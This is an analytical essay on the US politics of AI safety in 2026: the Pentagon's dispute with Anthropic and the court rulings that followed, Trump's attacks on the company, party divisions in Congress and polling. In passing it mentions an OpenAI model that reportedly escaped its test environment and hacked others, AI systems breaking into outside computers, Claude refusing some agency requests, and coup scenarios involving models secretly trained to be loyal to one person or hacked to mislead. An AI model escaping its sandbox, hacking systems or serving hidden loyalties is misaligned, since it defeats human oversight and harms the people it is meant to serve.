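The department also worried that Claude might fail when it was needed. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. An officer in the middle of an attack could hardly wait for that. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. This made Michael worry that the company might make its software stop working. Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

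Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, because it did not think Claude could do this reliably enough when a mistake could kill people. A manufacturer has some standing to make that judgment because it has seen how its models fail in testing. Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from knowledge of the models and were not meant as "second-guessing" the military's expertise.

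Anthropic based its objection to surveillance on gaps in the law, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can legally buy Americans' location records from data brokers. A few analysts could never read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of every person in a city. Under a rule of "all lawful uses", the government could do this until Congress or a court stopped it. In an essay that January, Amodei had called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Vance had raised the same worry in Paris about foreign governments, and Amodei was applying it to the American government.

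Lin mostly sided with Anthropic on the facts about Claude's reliability. The executive's question had not led to any attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to it. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Once the military installs Claude, the company cannot alter it or shut it down. But the government's argument about accountability does not depend on these facts. A contract is a poor way to decide how much a democracy may watch its citizens, and a company with the power to set limits may set bad ones. The problem for the government is that Congress had not decided either, and the department was meanwhile asking for the freedom to do anything not yet forbidden.

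Each side could have kept its principle if the Pentagon had bought from another company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. The lawsuits are about what the government did beyond changing suppliers.

### The penalties

On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He wrote that the United States would never let "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fought, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The ban would have covered, for instance, an aircraft manufacturer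 that used Claude only in its payroll office. Hegseth also accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of "corporate virtue-signaling".

Trump and Hegseth were applying the label "woke" to Anthropic itself, regardless of what its position was. Neither disputed restriction concerned race, sex, bias or misinformation, the subjects that Republicans had previously called woke, and many conservatives distrust federal surveillance.

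The personnel office complied the same day by blocking Claude, and the Treasury, the State Department and Veterans Affairs followed within days. The General Services Administration said it was "rejecting attempts to politicize work" on national security. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Michael gave his reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He warned of hidden biases and "backdoors" in a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Many AI safety researchers share this fear, since nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Michael also cited Anthropic's public conduct, including its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email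 to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose at least half of its defense-related revenue, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by billions of dollars.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the appeals court in Washington. On March 26, Lin suspended all of the measures before her. On April 8, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges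 managing military technology in wartime.

The courts then reached opposite results. The table compares Lin's ruling with the appeals court's opinion, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Question | San Francisco, August 27, 2026 | Washington, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Judge Lin | Judges Katsas and Rao; Judge Henderson dissented |
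| Which law? | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What is a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function; no bad motive needed |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, the company's public criticism was a substantial motive | No, the cause was its refusal of a contract term |
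| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, the chance should have come first | Yes, a chance to respond afterward was enough |
| Result | Against the government on most claims | Against Anthropic |

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but under the 2018 act it thought Anthropic's "noble intentions" were irrelevant. It accepted that the company had no hidden switch, but was concerned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

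The courts disagreed about the First Amendment. Both accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech. The appeals court thought the department would have excluded any company that refused a term it considered essential. Lin thought the timing and the language showed otherwise. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials raised that possibility only after the dispute became public. She acknowledged that the department could choose any vendor it liked but concluded that it had set out to make "a public example" of Anthropic.

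Henderson argued in her dissent that Congress had aimed the 2018 act at deception, and that it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next vendor would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This is the ruling's most worrying consequence for anyone who wants companies to be able to refuse a government. A vendor that sets limits now risks losing its customers who sell to the military, as well as the sale itself.

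Party does not explain the split completely. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. The supporting briefs crossed party lines much further. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists filings for Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group, filed a brief on free speech grounds, according to BCLP (2026), the law firm that wrote it. The docket shows one supporting brief for the government, from Thayer. Several of the groups supporting Anthropic were defending contractors or the First Amendment more than AI safety, but conservatives and libertarians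 still publicly sided with a company that Trump had called radical left.

The rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, including when contractors supply it, but Lin blocked Trump's ban on civilian agencies using Claude and Hegseth's ban on Anthropic's unrelated business with contractors. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

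### "Hoax"

The quarrel became a campaign issue in September 2026, two months before the midterm elections. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that month and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On September 12 Amodei urged the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to AFP's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces* (2026). Trump told reporters in Ireland the next day that people raising these fears were "bringing up things that won't happen".

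On September 14 Trump went much further, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed that his administration had already stopped people such as Amodei, "who is now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", from doing bad things. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*). That day he called into a technology conference in Los Angeles, dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", and promised that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of spreading the panic.

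These posts contain an argument as well as abuse. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", so new rules would only help China catch up. He has a point if existing powers are enough, but he did not say which of them would let officials find a dangerous model before its release. A guardrail that consists of the president's own judgment also cannot restrain the president, and the Pentagon dispute was about that kind of limit.

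Trump's account also conflicts with Sacks's. Sacks had argued that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit, while Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election and to competition from open-source AI. But Coxon had accused Anthropic itself of recklessness, which the company would have had little reason to arrange, and Musk, who joined the call to slow down, was not a Democratic ally.

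Vance was milder, telling reporters moments before Trump's post that the best way to regulate AI would be "a consensus between both Congress and the administration".

### The memo on effective altruism

The following week, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it with Trump in mind. The memo presents the movement as a fringe group that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to the movement's work on animal welfare. The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people behind the network and calls their connections "The Anthropic knot".

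The memo also brings in abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and Bankman-Fried. It does not directly connect the first three to Amodei, and it does not show that his warnings about AI are wrong. Veganism, for example, has no bearing on whether a model could escape human control. But the memo may be politically effective for that reason, since it lets a conservative reject the warnings without considering them.

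Anthropic has tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Dario Amodei has denied being a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Some people doubt these denials because of family and funding ties to the movement, but a person can have friends in a movement and share some of its concerns without holding all of its positions.

Effective altruism also has critics outside the Republican Party. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous, and that its claims about AI safety were "bullshit". The donor has a financial interest in the subject, as do the technology executives who have criticized Amodei's warnings. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are trying to promote a more hopeful message about AI. Part of their complaint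 is that talk of catastrophe turns the public against the industry, and none of it concerns which party Amodei supports.

Some of the administration's hostility is more personal than ideological. White House allies think Anthropic employs too many Biden-era liberals and Californians. When some Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird".

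### Working with Anthropic anyway

Officials continued to work with the company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would share Mythos, a new model with unusually strong hacking abilities, with selected organizations so they could repair their software. It briefed several agencies first. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which still officially considered Anthropic a supply chain risk.

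Lin saw this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. A defender could answer that an agency may need a tool badly enough to accept a risky supplier, especially if the tool can find flaws before an enemy does. That argument would justify using Mythos under supervision, but it is harder to reconcile with Trump's claim in February that "We don't need it, we don't want it". In early September Michael wrote on X that the label still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

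The memo became public on September 24, and the Pentagon won in the appeals court the next day. On September 29, Amodei signed the White House Accord alongside Trump. The accord committed companies to monitor whether their models do what developers intend, although Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax two weeks earlier.

By May, the attacks on Anthropic had apparently done little to divide the public. An annual survey of corporate reputations by Axios and the Harris Poll that month, three months after Trump called Anthropic a radical left company, found that Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of it differed by only one point. Their ratings of OpenAI, which had taken the Pentagon's deal, differed by 12 points, with Republicans more favorable. The survey came before the September posts and the memo, so it cannot measure their effect.

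## How far Congress and the public divided by party

Members of Congress divided by party over how much to regulate AI, although some Republicans and Democrats kept writing safety bills together. Voters of both parties still want roughly the same rules. Researchers do not seem to have measured whether the word "safety" itself caused division.

### Sorting the members of Congress

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, published results from a database of what members of Congress had said and proposed about AI. She found enough material to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress, as critical, positive or mixed. She usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or made skeptical statements, and usually as positive if they wanted deregulation to help AI advance. Mathur then emailed every member to check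 the labels. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and she changed some labels in response.

Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and less than 15% were critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and less than 15% were positive.

Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective", and she changed some labels after hearing from Democrats' offices. Her first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their press staff anxiously called and wrote to say that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned that AI might lead to "a revolution on our hands". After Mathur emailed him, he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and she moved him to mixed. Without such changes, nearly 70% of Democrats would have counted as critical. Only one Republican office asked for a new label, because it considered its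 boss very positive, not mixed.

A bigger limitation is that the labels describe attitudes to AI in general. Mathur gives Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as an example of a positive member because he wrote an article in favor of easier permits for AI infrastructure. The article is weak evidence of whether he would want the government to test models for weapons risks. Every Republican Mathur talked to accepted at least some regulation.

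Newsweek's staff rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The magazine's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Both findings could be right. Mathur gave each member a single label, so a strong view on data centers could determine that label. Newsweek's averages may also understate the division, because members who have said little about a subject presumably score near the middle, which would pull the averages together. The parties' scores on national security, 4.4 and 3.9, counted as close, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026).

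Catastrophic risk divides the parties less than regulation does. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe (2026) used an AI model to score statements by members of Congress about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Democrats and Republicans showed no obvious difference in how seriously they took the idea. They also differed little in their concern about human extinction, though most of the members with the strongest concern were Democrats. Roe left out 151 members because the model found no substantial quotations from them.

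By November such concern was common. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. An AI model did the first grading here too, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators' grades but fewer of the representatives'.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

The warnings from AI company employees in early September revived interest in several bipartisan bills. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks including loss of control. They asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel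 Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

The most likely vehicle was a Senate bill that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, was also working on it. On September 10, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

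Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that they also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and that the draft would have overridden state AI laws. Republican leaders were at least willing to discuss a power to block releases, which would have gone well beyond the reports that Biden's order required.

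The talks soon ran into trouble. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and raised her concerns in public, according to Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). She opposed a light-touch approach and would not override state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. Republicans also resisted, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump called the warnings a hoax. Thom Tillis, the retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected that word but still wanted industry to begin by regulating itself.

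Time was also short, because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Republicans could not pass a bill alone, since most Senate bills need 60 votes. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

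The reported disputes were about how strict the rules should be, who should write them and what would happen to state laws. Members of both parties had disagreed in 2024 about the same questions, most of which the House task force deferred that year. No senator in these accounts objected to calling the subject "safety".

Cantwell went further on October 7, when she published a framework under which NIST would set standards for the most advanced models, and government and outside testers would examine them continuously. Independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to report safety incidents. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, the Indiana Republican, that relied on voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The gap between the parties therefore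 widened partly because Democrats had moved toward stricter rules. Between the bill and the framework, AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers, which gave Democrats a reason to make that move.

### After the midterms

In November, Democrats won both chambers, and some of them began to treat AI safety as an issue for their party. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. In the letter, published by his office (2026), he named "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" as the new majority's priorities. He also proposed a select committee on AI, partly to position Democrats as "the party Americans trust to act in their best interests".

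Republicans had spent three years associating AI safety with Democrats, and Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, presented that association as an advantage. This is unusually direct evidence of a politician trying to claim the term. But his proposals, such as outside evaluation of models and work on cyber and biological risks, overlap with what Hawley and even the White House have supported. He also asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems on their own.

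Van Hollen answered with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He described the legislation he wanted to pass as bipartisan, and it would need Republican support. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

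Two Democrats and a Republican in the House are launching the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The founders are Moran, a Texas Republican, and the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, who served on the 2024 task force. Whitesides described the goal as "safe, secure, and controllable AI", which is close to the title of Biden's revoked order. Moran evidently did not think the word "safety" would do him serious political harm in Texas, but one Republican founder is weak evidence about the rest of his party.

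### What voters want

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an earlier American study, found that identifying as a Republican or a Democrat was unrelated to people's concern about AI, their support for developing it, or their view of its risks and benefits.

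The longest series comes from Pew Research Center. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) report that in June 2025 almost the same share of each party was more concerned than excited about AI. The share had risen among Democrats from 31% in 2021 to 51%, and had fallen among Republicans by nine points since 2023. Republicans had been the more worried party while Biden's officials were building federal AI safety policy.

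The table gives party breakdowns from Pew, the Axios Harris survey of May 2026, a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The last is a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that does research and polling on advanced AI. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

| Date and source | What respondents said | Republicans | Democrats |
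|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Anderson and Bishop | Trust the US a lot or some to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |
| June 2025, Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| May 2026, Axios | Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 44% | 35% |
| May 2026, Axios | Expect AI to harm their career opportunities and wages | 32% | 40% |
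| June 2026, AI Policy Institute | Prefer mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation | 77% | 82% |
| June 2026, AI Policy Institute | Support mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| June 2026, AI Policy Institute | Support national security testing by the government | 65% | 56% |
| July 2026, University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is somewhat, mostly or very risky for society | 84% | 85% |

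The widest gap is over trust in the government to regulate AI, and which party is more distrustful depends on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way. These answers do not show how much regulation people want, since a Democrat who distrusts Trump's regulators may still want much stricter regulation.

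In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

Newsweek reported in December that 91% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted the United States to establish safety guardrails for AI. Most Republicans must have agreed. Even if Republicans had been only 30% of the sample and had made up all of the other 9%, about 70% of Republicans would still have wanted guardrails.

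The AI Policy Institute's results warrant more caution. Its respondents had volunteered for online panels, and several of its questions made regulation look moderate by placing it between no rules and a ban. The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so even a nine-point gap between the parties could be partly chance. Other polls have found more division. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), by the consultancy Penta Group, cites another of the institute's results, a 12-point gap over requiring a safety review before release. A gap of that size can still leave majorities of both parties in favor.

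A general wish for guardrails may also be shallow. People can easily agree to "standards" without knowing what they would cost or prohibit, much as state legislators once voted for AI bills from which each party expected different results. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) notes that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. However, these November exit polls do not settle how strong the wish for guardrails is, because the question combined two subjects.

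Politicians divided over data centers much more than voters did. Penta Group cites a poll in which 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national moratorium on building data centers. Republicans in Congress, on average, promoted them, so they disagreed with many of their own voters.

### A party gap that was mostly about education

Using Gallup's survey of American workers, *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. This gap has little to do with party, so it does not necessarily show that Republicans were more suspicious of the technology or Democrats more enthusiastic.

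But workers with more education are more likely to be Democrats and to have jobs in which AI is useful. When Bloom and Makridis compared Democrats and Republicans with the same level of education, the difference in AI use was too small to distinguish from chance. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more.

Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans were statistically indistinguishable in their fear of losing a job to AI, but by early 2026 there was a small gap of 4.2 percentage points that education and occupation did not explain. In the Axios Harris survey, Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans about careers and wages, which Axios suggests partly reflects the worries of younger workers, who lean left. Voters may have begun to divide by party over how AI will affect them, though they still mostly agree on what the government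 should do about it.

### The effect of the word "safety"

Safe to Say, an anonymous website that offers advice on AI messaging, tells readers to avoid the term "AI safety" because it is "being politically coded as partisan", and to talk about standards instead. This shows that some advocates believe the term loses them support, but they could be wrong.

The poll results give little sign that the word "safety" put Republicans off. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans supported safety testing and 65% supported national security testing. The two questions differed in more than that word, since the safety tests were mandatory and took place before release, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. The institute also asked voters whether the government should focus on safety review or on AI opportunity, the choice Vance had posed in Paris, and 69% chose safety review while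 19% chose opportunity.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an older survey in which respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1, a strong focus on safety in AI regulation, to 7, a strong focus on innovation. A group of 1,477 people who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats scored 3.14, on the safety side of the midpoint. The word "safety" evidently did not put many of them off in 2024. Repeating the question now could show whether Republicans have moved.

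In an experiment in the same study, some people read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively and others read about Republican candidates doing so. This tested whether people excuse their own party, but not whether they would accept a warning from one party and reject the same warning from the other.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) addresses the question more directly. It hypothesizes that Republicans would accept content moderation by AI more readily when the reason was safety than when it was reducing bias, because conservatives value security and protection. This hypothesis is sensible and conflicts with the idea that "safety" is a Democratic word, but it concerns what AI systems allow people to post or see, not tests of dangerous models.

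*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested arguments about AI risk on 1,063 people. Arguments about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize the public, while arguments about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This may help explain why the Republicans who opposed the ban on state laws talked so much about children. If an argument about extinction does poorly with everyone, its poor showing among Republicans is not a sign of political coding.

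The best evidence about messengers comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI risk. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

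Conservatives also preferred specific measures, such as a requirement to report incidents, to "more regulation" in general. Focus groups are small, however. The firm had also replaced a set of messengers with an event, so it did not measure whether a Republican messenger would have done better than a Democratic one.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to see the same proposal under different names, such as "AI safety testing" and either "AI security testing" or "AI guardrails", so the effect of the word "safety" is unmeasured. A survey experiment could measure it cheaply, and could also attribute each version to a Republican or a Democrat.

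### Other explanations for the division

The simplest alternative explanation is that Republicans dislike regulation in general. Republican and Democratic state legislators were already 29 points apart on formal regulation of AI in the winter of 2021–22, before most politicians had heard of AI safety. Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told NOTUS when discussing AI, "The less government is involved in this, the better." He would presumably have held that view whether or not the issue was called AI safety.

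Republicans' dislike of regulation explains which side each party took, but not when. They disliked it at least as much in 2024, when they worked with Democrats on the task force. It is also a poor fit for some of the bills. According to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, Republican bills in Congress tend to regulate the development of models, while Democratic ones tend to punish individuals who misuse them. The Republican approach is the more intrusive one, so a party that merely disliked regulation would be unlikely to choose it.

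Loyalty to the president explains the timing better. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that Utah Republicans had their own AI safety bill until the Trump administration told them it categorically opposed the bill.

Voters' views, too, seem to depend on which party holds the presidency. The reversal in Pew's figures on trust followed the change of president. *Support for AI Development* (2024), based on a daily survey, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, the month after Trump won. Its author suggests that people may support powerful new technologies more when their own party is in power.

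Party loyalty did not always determine positions on AI regulation. All but one senator voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, and Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters were "not buying this idea" that having no regulation would be best.

Industry money is a weaker explanation for the party divide. The AI super PACs supported candidates in both parties, so their spending should have divided each party internally at least as much as it divided Republicans from Democrats. Money may instead have kept Democrats from moving further. When Mathur asked why many Democrats avoided the "critical" label, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution cited the "tremendous amount of money" that AI interests were putting into the election. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican from Kentucky, thinks donations have compromised Congress as a whole,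 and told Amodei he doubts it will "ever bite the hand that feeds it".

Trump's opposition and an older Republican dislike of regulation can explain most of the division in Congress, even if the word "safety" had no effect. The word could still have helped sustain the division by letting Republicans guess which side a bill came from before reading it. If so, replacing the word would help most with undecided members and very little with those who are following the president.

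## What this means for work against AI-enabled authoritarianism

Anti-authoritarian AI work is not yet associated with either party, mainly because few politicians have heard of it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people at a handful of organizations working to keep AI from putting extreme power in very few hands. A post with the same title on the forum LessWrong attributes most of the work to three organizations. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million. The industry's super PAC spent twice that against Alex Bores in a single primary. Because the field is so small, the first prominent person to attack or adopt it could determine its political reputation.

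### How the label could spread

One of the fullest accounts of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It was published by Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, and the paper argues that AI able to do their jobs would weaken this check. A leader could openly replace staff with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to him, and those models could build the same loyalty into later models and eventually into military systems. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy to themselves.

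This work shares people and funding with AI safety. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while employed at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, though they note that the views are their own. They thank Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former head, who is now at Anthropic, and several well-known AI safety researchers. These acknowledgments alone would have given whoever drew "The Anthropic knot" for the White House in September 2026 grounds to include Forethought. Readers who already distrust the network may dismiss the argument without examining it, even though these ties don't make it wrong.

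The vocabulary overlaps too. Forethought recommends red-teaming, "alignment audits", and sharing information with "AI Safety Institutes", advice it published seven weeks before the American institute was renamed. Rewording can only partly reduce this overlap, because the technical work is similar. In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for hidden aims, and they need many of the same methods whether the aims arose by accident in training or an executive planted them.

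The proposals could also become associated with one party even if the field had no ties to AI safety. Forethought wants governments to divide control of military AI among several officials, buy it from several suppliers, and keep government AI from serving "partisan interests". These rules all limit whoever runs the executive branch. While that person is a Republican, many Republicans will see the rules as criticism of their president, and some Democrats will support them for the same reason. Under a Democratic president, the parties might reverse their positions.

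Forethought also put some hope in governments' contracts with AI suppliers, reasoning that a government cannot change a supplier's terms unilaterally. Ten months later the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two such terms and penalized it for refusing. Defending a rule can therefore bring people into conflict with the party in power even when the rule's wording favors neither party.

### Whom the coup report names

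Davidson and his colleagues identify potential coup leaders by office, as leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, without naming parties or living politicians. In one invented scenario, a chief executive has his robot workforce build an army of tiny drones. In another, a group of officers hacks the military's AI adviser so that it tells everyone the coup has already succeeded. They consider company leaders the most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems.

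"AI-Enabled Coups" appeared in April 2025, three months into Trump's second term. In one scenario, "a popular president" deploys AI throughout the executive branch, demands that it put his directives first, and ignores the media outcry and resignations. American readers of either party could take this president to be Trump. A year earlier, the same scenario would have brought a different president or no particular president to mind.

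The researchers' proposals offer better protection against a partisan reading. They want companies to inform legislators "from all major parties" about what the most powerful models can do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson suggested giving 100 members of each party in Congress access to the best AI for political strategy, so that neither party could use it to outmaneuver the other. Forethought also argues that even powerful leaders should want such limits, because nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power. This is a good argument to put to a senator who may be in the minority in two years, but it is less persuasive to a president, who already holds office.

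In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Davidson said that being explicit about coups helps people think clearly but is often a poor way to talk to others, because the word sounds extreme and "it sounds like you're pointing fingers to individuals". For the problem of secret loyalties, he prefers the term "system integrity", meaning that a system does what its makers say it does and nobody has tampered with it. For the danger from a head of state, he suggests "checks and balances" and "rule of law". 80,000 Hours similarly recommends "power concentration" over "power grabs", which it considers "spicier".

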